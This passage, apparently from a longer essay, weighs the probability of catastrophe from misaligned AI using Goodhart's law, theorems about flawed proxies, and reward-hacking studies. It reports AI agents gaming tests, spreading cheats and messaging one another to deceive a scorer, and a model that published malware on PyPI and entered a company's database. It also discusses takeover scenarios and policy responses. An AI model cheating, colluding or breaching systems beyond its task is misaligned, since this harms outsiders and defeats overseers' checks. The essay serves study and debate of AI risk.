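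Most of the survival probability in his three-step estimate came from the chance that AGI would take longer than he expected. If it arrived by 2070, his other two steps would make catastrophe 90 percent likely. He gave a 95 percent chance that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use, and a 95 percent chance that the misaligned ones then disempower humanity. To defend those numbers, a pessimist needs to explain how training shapes an AI's aims and what a very capable AI would do if its aims were slightly wrong.

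## Whether strong optimization turns a small flaw into near-certain failure

One argument for sharing Soares's confidence that misaligned AI systems would disempower humanity concerns *optimization*, which means searching many options for the one that scores highest. If the scoring is slightly wrong, the search tends to pick an option whose score is too high, because the error helps that option win. A more powerful search covers more options, so it finds bigger errors. If this is right, a superintelligence with a nearly correct goal could be as deadly as one with a strange goal.

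### Goodhart's law

Suppose an employer gives 1,000 applicants a test, and each score is partly ability and partly luck. The luck averages out across all the applicants, but the top scorer was probably lucky as well as able, and is probably less able than the score suggests. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable target that stands in for what the employer wants.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) take this wording from Marilyn Strathern and ask how bad the effect can get.

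In the law's adversarial form, the error comes from someone's effort instead of luck. Once applicants learn how the employer marks the test, they can practice for the test instead of the job. This form should worry people most about a superintelligence, because an AI that understands how people judge it could produce whatever earns their approval, including a false appearance of safety.

### How much of the gain is real

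Call the proxy score U, the true value V and the error X, so that U = V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of zero and the same variance, or spread. A high score then gives no hint about which of the two produced it, so on average each contributed half:

E[V | U = u] = u ÷ 2

Here E means the average, and the bar again means "given". If the value and the error have equal variances, an option that scores 10 points above the average is about 5 points better in true value. The true share of the gain is smaller if the error varies more than the value, and falls to one tenth if the error has nine times the variance. But the share doesn't shrink as the search covers more options. With equal variances, the top scorer among 1,000 random options has a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the top scorer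 among a million about 3.4. The employer's hires still tend to fall short of their test scores, but testing more applicants leads to better hires on average.

The result is different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns have heavy tails. An option can get a very high score because it is excellent or because of an extreme error. When extreme errors are much more common than excellent options, nearly all the top scorers are ordinary options. The table shows the average true value of the options that score above a given threshold. The true value follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed error follows a standard example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

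| Minimum score | True value with normal error | True value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Mild selection helps even when the error has a heavy tail, but strong selection throws the benefit away. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain goes to zero in the limit under these assumptions:

- The value and the error are independent.
- The value has a finite average.
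- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stricter condition than having a heavy tail. Roughly, when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them did nearly all the work.
- The value's tail is lighter than the error's by a wide enough margin.

If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, and the true value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit as selection gets stronger. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only options whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average have any error, and that error is large. The top scorers then come almost entirely from this group, so their average true value never exceeds one standard deviation above the average, however strong the selection (the paper gives the limit as zero).

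Companies that train chatbots use a proxy of this kind. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people judge a chatbot's answers, a second system (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot, because the reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on.

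Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty guarantees nothing if the reward has a heavy tail. A chatbot could answer as before nearly all the time and, very rarely, give an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high with almost no drift, even though its answers were no better. The proof shows that such a chatbot is possible, but not that training would produce it.

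Tests of two open reward models found that the scores mostly had light tails, and a deliberate search for text that one of them overrated found only small gains. Developers can also rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward, though a cap distorts tasks such as trading stocks, where rare large gains and losses matter most.

The light tails are puzzling because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made the results worse, which light-tailed, independent errors can't do. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that some features that wrongly raise an answer's score also make the answer worse.

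### From no gain to actual harm

In the heavy-tailed case, true value returns to its level before selection, so people end up no better or worse off than if they had picked an option at random. A catastrophe requires true value to fall far below that level.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes how strong optimization can turn a small flaw into failure. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy objective they give an AI includes only some of them. All the attributes depend on limited resources, so once those are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

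Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and that the designers reward only revenue and engagement. At first the total can rise along with the reward, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the reward is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which leaves a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

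The fall from 16 to 14.1 is small because diversity and well-being can't go below zero here. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The proxy must leave out at least one attribute and never change. The AI must keep optimizing until its proxy score is as close as possible to the best attainable. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall so low that its loss outweighs everything gained. If all these conditions hold, the outcome is bad whichever attributes the designers include in the proxy and whatever method the AI uses.

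Pessimists think a superintelligence would meet these conditions. People need land, energy and food, and an AI whose aim didn't involve people could use the same resources for something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how small the original mistake can be. In its example, an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to a final goal. It gets a large reward for reaching the goal, but must then spend a very long time in an unrewarding state. If the proxy reward mistakenly gives the agent even a twentieth of the final reward for being in the intermediate state, the best policy under that proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal. An AI that learned to value money or influence even slightly for its own sake could go wrong in the same way.

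Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also described two ways a flawed proxy can still benefit people. If the AI leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody can list everything that should stay the same. People can also update the proxy as the world changes. They are then sure to benefit if the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most at the time, and if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. Pessimists deny that a superintelligence would be slow or would let people correct it, especially if people have only one chance. Those claims are about speed and power, and no theorem about flawed proxies can establish them.

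### What current systems do with a flawed target

AI systems have exploited flawed targets for years. By 2016, researchers had trained an AI on a racing video game, and it earned a high score without finishing the course. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, and they have recently begun to measure it on a large scale.

In *Every Model Cheats*, published in July 2026, the security researcher Michael Kouremetis tested 22 leading models on 23 hacking exercises and found that 37 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. When the instructions listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the computers that ran the test, and four models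 cheated more with a warning than without one. Closing one loophole partly redirected the cheating to another, as the pessimists' argument predicts.

Rates of cheating vary greatly between AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are uncertain because Gray Swan ran each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

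The most capable models do not always cheat most, which suggests that stronger optimization alone does not lead to more exploitation. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the two lowest published rates, while the older Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating by every model it checked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent for three successive OpenAI models, with no clear trend. The Decoder quotes the institute's explanation that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Developers therefore have some control over how far their systems exploit a flaw.

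A pessimist can answer that a low cheating rate is itself a proxy. Once companies train their models to score well on such tests, Goodhart's law applies to the tests too, and a model might learn to cheat only where nobody is checking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Asking the models doesn't help much. The British institute, AISI, found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

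Cheating can also spread among AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents shared a record of their work and knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated while the record was empty, and 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of the others. If a safety plan relies on many AIs to check one another, we can't assume that they will fail independently.

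Still, few cheats do much damage. An agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of its tasks is almost certain to cheat at least once in a thousand tasks, but to estimate the probability of catastrophe, we would also need to know how often a cheat is disastrous. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent of them as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. The reports also involve systems far less powerful than a superintelligence would be.

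### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

More serious evidence comes from four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

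Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address, and signing up for one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It found none, and instead used a free email service to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence otherwise. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

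Anthropic concluded that the model pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. This closely resembles what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The target was the hidden text, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, so the interests of outsiders were an omitted attribute. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.

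The incidents lack other parts of the pessimists' story. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, although it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. So training can reduce the problem, but 30 percent is still high.

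The finding about concealment applies only to these four cases. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that separate British tests did find signs of deception. The finding about coordination doesn't extend to other companies either. Faisal says that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. Faisal also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. That is some evidence that a small flaw can grow, though these agents too were trying to score well on a task people had set them.

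### Whether a small difference in values matters

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace divides the argument for catastrophe into three claims: that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad, and that the systems will be able to overpower humanity. She finds gaps in each.

One objection is that small differences in values may be harmless. People's values differ from their neighbors' and their grandparents', yet few of us would call it a catastrophe if a neighbor's values shaped the future. A range of values therefore seems acceptable, and an AI that missed its exact target might still fall within that range. Children also learn values imperfectly, from limited and inconsistent examples and with no exact specification. Most still grow up with acceptable values, so imperfect training might work for AI too.

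Pessimists reply that values are fragile. *IABIED Book Review* quotes an older essay that imagines an AI with every human value except caring about conscious experience. Such an AI might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. The example shows that leaving out one value could ruin the future by human standards, but it doesn't show that most small errors would be as harmful, or that they would lead to extinction or a loss of control.

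Children start with human brains, and no child grows up able to remake the world alone. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting things that used to go along with this, such as sweet food and sex, and later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. They could do so only once they had the technology, so good behavior in a weak AI may reveal little about a strong one. But the comparison is less alarming given that there are now more than eight billion people. If the standard is passing on genes, the result has not yet been a catastrophe.

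Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that the error will be small. In their view, engineers can't reliably give an AI any chosen aim, however well they specify it, because many different aims can produce the same behavior in training. If so, the case for catastrophe hardly needs Goodhart's law. But it then depends on a claim about how training works, which theorems about slightly flawed proxies don't support. The review mentions the obvious remedy of training on more varied situations, so that fewer wrong aims would produce the right behavior in training.

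A different objection is that a trained system need not maximize anything. Training rewards certain behavior, but the resulting system may just have a collection of habits and concerns. A father who loves his daughter acts on that love without searching the world for whatever would make him feel it most strongly. An AI like this would have little reason to look for cases where its values give absurd results. The theorems would then apply to the training process, which does search for high scores, but not necessarily to the finished AI.

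Pessimists can answer that companies want systems that can do difficult things. Grace's own outline lists reasons to expect goal-directed AI, including its economic value and the possibility that training produces it without anyone intending it. An AI can also cause trouble without maximizing. In the table of true values above, the options only have to pass a minimum score, and a high enough minimum removes nearly all the benefit. But modest demands can be safe, since at a minimum score of 3, half the gain survives even with a heavy-tailed error. The danger depends on how strongly the AI optimizes, which its makers may be able to influence.

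In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already addresses many of Grace's objections, that slight changes to the argument for AI risk avoid others, and that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. But they leave aside how hard alignment is and how likely people are to solve it anyway. So even if their reply succeeds, it supports taking the danger seriously but doesn't justify a probability of catastrophe above 90 percent.

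### The premises that near-certainty needs

To get from "flaws get exploited" to a probability of catastrophe above 90 percent, a pessimist has to defend several further claims about the first superintelligence:

- Its aim omits or distorts something that people need in order to survive or stay in control.
- It pursues that aim to an extreme instead of stopping at a result that is good enough.
- At that extreme, it uses up or takes over what people need.
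- Nobody corrects the aim in time.
- It can defeat everyone who resists, including people with other AI systems.

For this route to be 90 percent likely, these claims must have an average probability of about 98 percent, each given that the earlier ones are true. Catastrophe could also come by another route, but then the argument from optimization isn't what justifies the confidence.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Experiments show that leading AI systems find gaps between what people measure and what people want, and that some will harm outsiders to complete a task. This makes a flawed aim quite likely, although a flaw that lets a model cheat on a test is very different from one that omits human survival. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains why pursuing an incomplete aim to an extreme would be harmful, but it assumes that the AI keeps optimizing and that the aim never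 changes. No experiment has tested whether people could correct or resist a superintelligence.

It is especially hard to justify 98 percent confidence in the claim about extremes. Cheating rates range from under 1 percent to more than 60 percent depending on the model, and AISI attributes much of the variation to training. Someone who is only 85 percent confident in that claim can't reach 90 percent with this argument.

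## What happens if it is built, and what will happen

The argument from flawed aims starts with a superintelligence that already exists, so it can support only a *conditional claim*, a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence in a stated way. The unconditional claim that catastrophe will happen also needs a forecast of whether people will build a superintelligence, and by what methods. Someone could be 98 percent sure of the conditional claim and still think catastrophe unlikely, because they expect governments to stop the project.

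### How the qualification gets lost

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is narrower than its title. Kraus (2025) quotes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* as applying to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". It may not apply to a superintelligence built after decades of further research.

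The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out both phrases. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris complains that the authors often state or imply the unqualified claim in the text as well. Yudkowsky went further when, according to Kraus, he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That forecast has no condition, so the remaining half a percentage point has to cover every future in which people stop, find better methods or get lucky, as well as the chance that Roose dies of something else first.

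Readers drop the qualification too. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book argues that if companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, "it will mean the end of life on Earth". A hostile review, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, states the thesis as "if anyone builds AI, everyone everywhere, will die". Taken literally, this is already false, because people have built AI and it has not killed everyone.

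Harms holds that the book asserts an outcome, not a level of confidence in it. Besides the title thesis, Harms finds two claims in the book, that humanity may plausibly build a superintelligence with something like modern methods and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better ones. The book calls the title thesis "an easy call", but Harms says it is not an easy call whether humanity will build such an AI soon. MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up, so its staff predict, in Harms's words, "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

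### From the qualified claim to the title

Shlegeris is fairly sympathetic to the qualified claim, but he objects to the step from that claim to "everyone will die". He describes two ways to make that step and says each relies on a "tricky hypothesis".

One way is to assume that people will build superintelligence in a world much like today's. That could happen if it arrives very soon, or if weaker AI systems have little effect on the world before then. Shlegeris once thought Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing this. He argued it himself about five years before his review, until he began to change his mind about how abruptly AI would advance. He now thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this assumption, because they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive.

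The other way is to accept that the world may look very different by then, but to assume that the differences won't change the outcome. Superintelligence might be decades away, powerful AI might be in use for years before it, and researchers might have much more experience of AI systems causing harm that nobody intended. Shlegeris says the authors are confident that none of this would save us, yet their book hardly discusses it. He disagrees with them most on this point, because he expects the years before superintelligence to offer many chances to reduce the danger.

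Kraus thought it unrealistic to assume that the world will stay much the same, and that assumption looks weaker now than when he wrote. One commenter on the review thought in 2025 that it had recently become more plausible, because AI could earn gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but hadn't changed the economy much. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a world with no meaningful AI regulation, and its makers do no real safety testing. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By then six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and OpenAI had shelved a model that did badly in alignment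 tests. Because the world had started to react, the pessimists' forecast now depends mainly on the assumption that such reactions won't be enough.

In the comments on the review, one reader replied that the qualified claim still seemed "straightforwardly true". This reader had never heard a realistic story in which things turn out well without some agreement to hold off building superintelligence for quite a while. The reader gave perhaps a 5 to 15 percent chance that slightly superhuman AIs would help people reach such an agreement, but called this a terrible plan to rely on. Anyone who puts that chance above 10 percent, and expects humanity to survive if the agreement is reached, can't be 90 percent sure of catastrophe overall.

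Another commenter then described a scenario in which the American government and the leading companies gain several extra years. They build AI about as capable as top human experts, keep it under tight control, and use it to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Eventually they hand the work over to AIs that align their own successors. The first commenter replied that several extra years already counts as quite a while, and the two disagreed less than it had seemed. They still disagreed about what happens without the delay. The second commenter thought that if companies kept their natural pace and put about 5 percent of their effort into well-aimed alignment work, a takeover might be only 50 percent likely. Both put the chance of gaining more than a year at about 25 percent.

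Another commenter asked what "it" covers in the title. Someone whose safety plan might work has good reason to reject the title only if every company will follow that plan, which the commenter thought was probably too much to expect. This reading makes the conditional claim easier to defend, because one careless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe. But it also involves predicting whether careless developers will succeed in building it, which depends on what governments and rival companies do first.

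The changes before superintelligence will not all be helpful either. One commenter wanted the book to say that years of upheaval make the outcome harder to predict and so lower the probability that everyone dies. The defender of the qualified claim thought the upheaval would more likely add to the danger, because the money at stake would make it harder to stop when AI became really risky.

### Takeover without extinction

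Shlegeris also doubts part of the qualified claim. He thinks the book's arguments that an AI will have alien goals and conspire against people are much stronger for vastly superhuman systems than for barely superintelligent ones. And he doesn't think it is clear that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over.

The number of deaths may depend on how much stronger the AI is than its opponents. An AI barely able to take over might have to kill people to get what they own, even if it would prefer not to. Shlegeris expects fewer deaths from a vastly stronger AI, because it could take what it wanted without killing people. He thinks weaker systems are less likely to turn against people, though they would be deadlier if they did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction in both cases.

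The chance of extinction can be much lower than the chance of an AI takeover. Suppose that building superintelligence with present methods gives a 98 percent chance of a takeover and that, as Greenblatt guesses, a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction. The chance of extinction is then 24.5 percent. For "everyone dies" to be at least 90 percent likely, about 92 percent of takeovers would have to lead to extinction.

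People who survived an AI takeover would still have lost control of the future, so near-certainty of AI catastrophe doesn't require near-certainty of extinction. It also doesn't require a superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks people might cede control, deliberately or not, to AIs much weaker than the ones the book describes.

### Insufficient or unfinished

Pessimists who assume that changes before superintelligence won't matter need a reason to think safety work will fall short. Bensinger gave one in September 2025, in a long reply to MacAskill, who had posted a critical review of the book on X.

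Much of the exchange was a misunderstanding. Bensinger thought MacAskill was telling governments to do nothing while companies race to superintelligence. MacAskill answered that he did not believe this, that the situation was crazy, and that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. But he objected to the message that only a global halt can help. He would rather have people pursue every measure that lowers the risk somewhat, including ways of slowing the period when AI systems speed up AI research.

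MIRI considers present safety work insufficient for superintelligence, and Bensinger complained in turn that critics misread this as calling the work irrelevant. In MIRI's view, training leaves an AI with a tangle of partly conflicting drives, and engineers who see bad behavior suppress it without finding its cause. A model they have carefully trained to behave may misbehave when someone talks to it in Portuguese. Bensinger expects such patches to fail as AI systems become more capable and discover options that nobody trained them for. He thinks more time would help engineers no more than having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold. He also thinks AI assistants are unlikely to help enough, because one too weak to notice its own misaligned preferences is probably too weak to solve the problem.

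MacAskill thinks much of the alignment work is still to come and will be done under better conditions. He expects people to use AIs of roughly human ability to align slightly better ones, and so on. They might gain time by keeping untrustworthy AIs under control or by making deals with them. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger intelligence explosion, which would leave far less time for this work. He asked how anyone can be so confident that all these efforts together would be insufficient.

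Bensinger had evidence that such forecasts of steady progress can be too reassuring. Christiano, who did much to popularize them, put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30 percent in 2018. He later said he might raise it to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. Bensinger doesn't think gradual progress would help much anyway, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

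He also argued that MacAskill's hopes depend on several disputed premises, and that it would be hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all of them together. That would leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin, and nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds. MacAskill replied that the book wasn't arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin, and that he wasn't arguing against one. His reply seems right about near-certainty. Like a weak safety case, doubt that safety work will be enough doesn't show that it will fail. If alignment research really is at the stage of alchemy, that comparison would show that it will fail, but the two sides dispute whether it is at that stage.

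### Combining the two claims

Let M stand for someone building superintelligence with something like present methods, and X again for catastrophe. The overall probability is a weighted average, as before:

P(X) = P(X | M) × P(M) + P(X | not M) × P(not M)

Suppose that M is 85 percent likely, and that catastrophe is 98 percent likely given M. Futures with M then contribute 83.3 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe. To reach 90 percent overall, the other 15 percent of futures must contribute the remaining 6.7 points, so catastrophe must be at least about 45 percent likely in those. The table gives this minimum for other starting probabilities.

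| Chance of building it with present methods | Needed in other futures, if the conditional claim is 98% likely | Needed in other futures, if it is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | nothing | nothing |
| 90% | 18% | 45% |
| 85% | 45% | 62% |
| 70% | 71% | 78% |
| 50% | 82% | 85% |

Whether 45 percent is reasonable depends on what happens in the other futures. In some of them people build superintelligence with better methods that fail anyway, cede control to weaker AIs, or use AI to destroy themselves. In others nobody builds it. Suppose that the 15 percent consists of 10 points in which a ban holds and AI causes no catastrophe, and 5 in which people build superintelligence in some new way. Even if the new way were certain to fail, the total chance of catastrophe would be only 88.3 percent. A pessimist who is 98 percent sure of the conditional claim and gives a successful ban a one-in-ten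 chance therefore can't be 90 percent sure of catastrophe overall.

Much also depends on what counts as "present methods", and here people can appear to disagree when they don't. Imagine someone who expects three kinds of future:

- A rush to superintelligence with today's techniques has a 50 percent chance, and leads to catastrophe 98 percent of the time.
- A slower approach, with several years of AI-assisted safety research, has a 35 percent chance and fails half the time.
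- No superintelligence has a 15 percent chance, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe by other means.

The overall probability is about 67 percent whether or not the slower approach counts as a present method. If it counts, this person gives the conditional claim 78 percent and sounds like a moderate, but if it doesn't, they give it 98 percent and sound like a pessimist.

The conditional probability is more useful than the overall one to someone deciding whether to allow the project. An overall figure includes a guess about the decision itself, so it falls when a ban becomes more likely, even if superintelligence is as dangerous as before. Harms objects to people who consider their probability of doom low because humanity might stop. Bentham's Bulldog does some of this, since the blogger's 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents includes the chance of a global ban.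 Very high overall figures likewise rest partly on pessimism about politics, which readers may not share even if they accept everything the book says about AI.

### Why Soares holds both claims

Soares's 2022 estimate of more than 90 percent was unconditional. He said it stayed above 90 percent even after he allowed for the chance that humanity would avoid the alignment problem altogether. An unconditional estimate is a weighted average of the probability of catastrophe if the AI is built and the probability if it isn't. Anyone who puts that average above 90 percent and thinks catastrophe is less likely if the AI isn't built must also put the probability if it is built above 90 percent.

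He can hold both because he thinks the general incompetence that will stop companies from meeting the requirements for survival would also stop governments from halting them. After seeing the response to Covid, Soares called it wishful thinking to hope, as many people do, that an alarming accident will make the world take the danger seriously. He wrote that a shock tends to leave the world in some stranger state, not the one reformers wanted. After the 2012 American election, for example, he thought pressure building among voters might push both parties in directions he liked. He was right about the pressure, but the 2016 election was not what he had hoped for. He also noticed that technical researchers and policy people each tend to assume the other group is handling the problem.

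This makes his position consistent, but it also makes both estimates depend on one judgment. If he is too pessimistic about how people respond to danger, a halt and careful work on alignment are both more likely than he thinks, and each lowers the overall probability of catastrophe.

### Signs of a halt or a change of method

Soares made that judgment before most politicians had taken an interest in superintelligence. By September 2026, as Axios reported, warnings of human extinction were "breaking into the mainstream", and Anthropic researchers were giving them in public. Three events that month are some evidence of how institutions respond.

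On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

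In December the companies agreed to a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place. The commitments include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is what went wrong in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

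These commitments don't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight, and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports similar attacks on the accord as self-policing. Trump backed more data centers at the same time, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). His task force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

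The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders was still demanding a full ban in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. An American law would not bind developers elsewhere, so it would be only a step toward the treaty advocated in the book. Team Human, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

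OpenAI shelved a single model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) mentions increased deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of the models in Gray Swan's tests.

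These events fit what moderates expect from the years before superintelligence. Outside auditors and a canceled release are the kind of fairly incremental measures that Shlegeris prefers to a ban. A company found misalignment before release, canceled the release because of it, and soon had a model that behaved better on at least one test. Legislators are at least proposing a halt that would make the conditional claim irrelevant.

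The same events also fit the pessimists' account. Bensinger wrote in 2025 that AI companies make pleasant promises and drop them at the first inconvenience, and that they fix each mishap with a superficial patch before moving on to the next. On that view, a voluntary accord is one more such promise. Shelving the model delayed OpenAI by weeks, and its successor's good score could come from another patch. The signatories' first deadlines fall at the end of December, so nobody can yet say whether they will keep their word.

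So far none of this amounts to a halt or a new method, and it would be hard to justify a large change in anyone's estimate. But even a modest change can bring an estimate just above 90 percent below that level. Suppose a pessimist is 98 percent sure of the conditional claim, gives other futures a 20 percent risk, and used to think it 95 percent likely that someone would build superintelligence with present methods. Their overall estimate was 94 percent. If the events of 2026 persuade them to lower the 95 percent to 85, the overall estimate falls to 86 percent, even though their beliefs about AI haven't changed.

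## How much weight other worldviews may have

A person's opinions about politics, how training shapes an AI's aims, and how much we can learn from weaker systems are usually connected. Together they form a *worldview*, a broad set of assumptions about AI that implies a probability of catastrophe. Someone who finds the pessimists' worldview the most convincing may still suspect that another one is right, and their final estimate has to allow for that.

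### The most that a rival view can weigh

Near-certainty doesn't require every credible worldview to predict catastrophe. Suppose there are two, a pessimistic one that puts the chance of catastrophe at 98 percent and a rival that puts it at 10 percent. Let w be the probability that the rival is the right one. The total is then a weighted average, as it was for a single argument that might fail:

P(X) = (1 − w) × 0.98 + w × 0.10

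For a total of 90 percent, w can be at most 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 9.1 percent. For a total of 95 percent, it can be at most 3.4 percent. The table gives the limit for other rivals.

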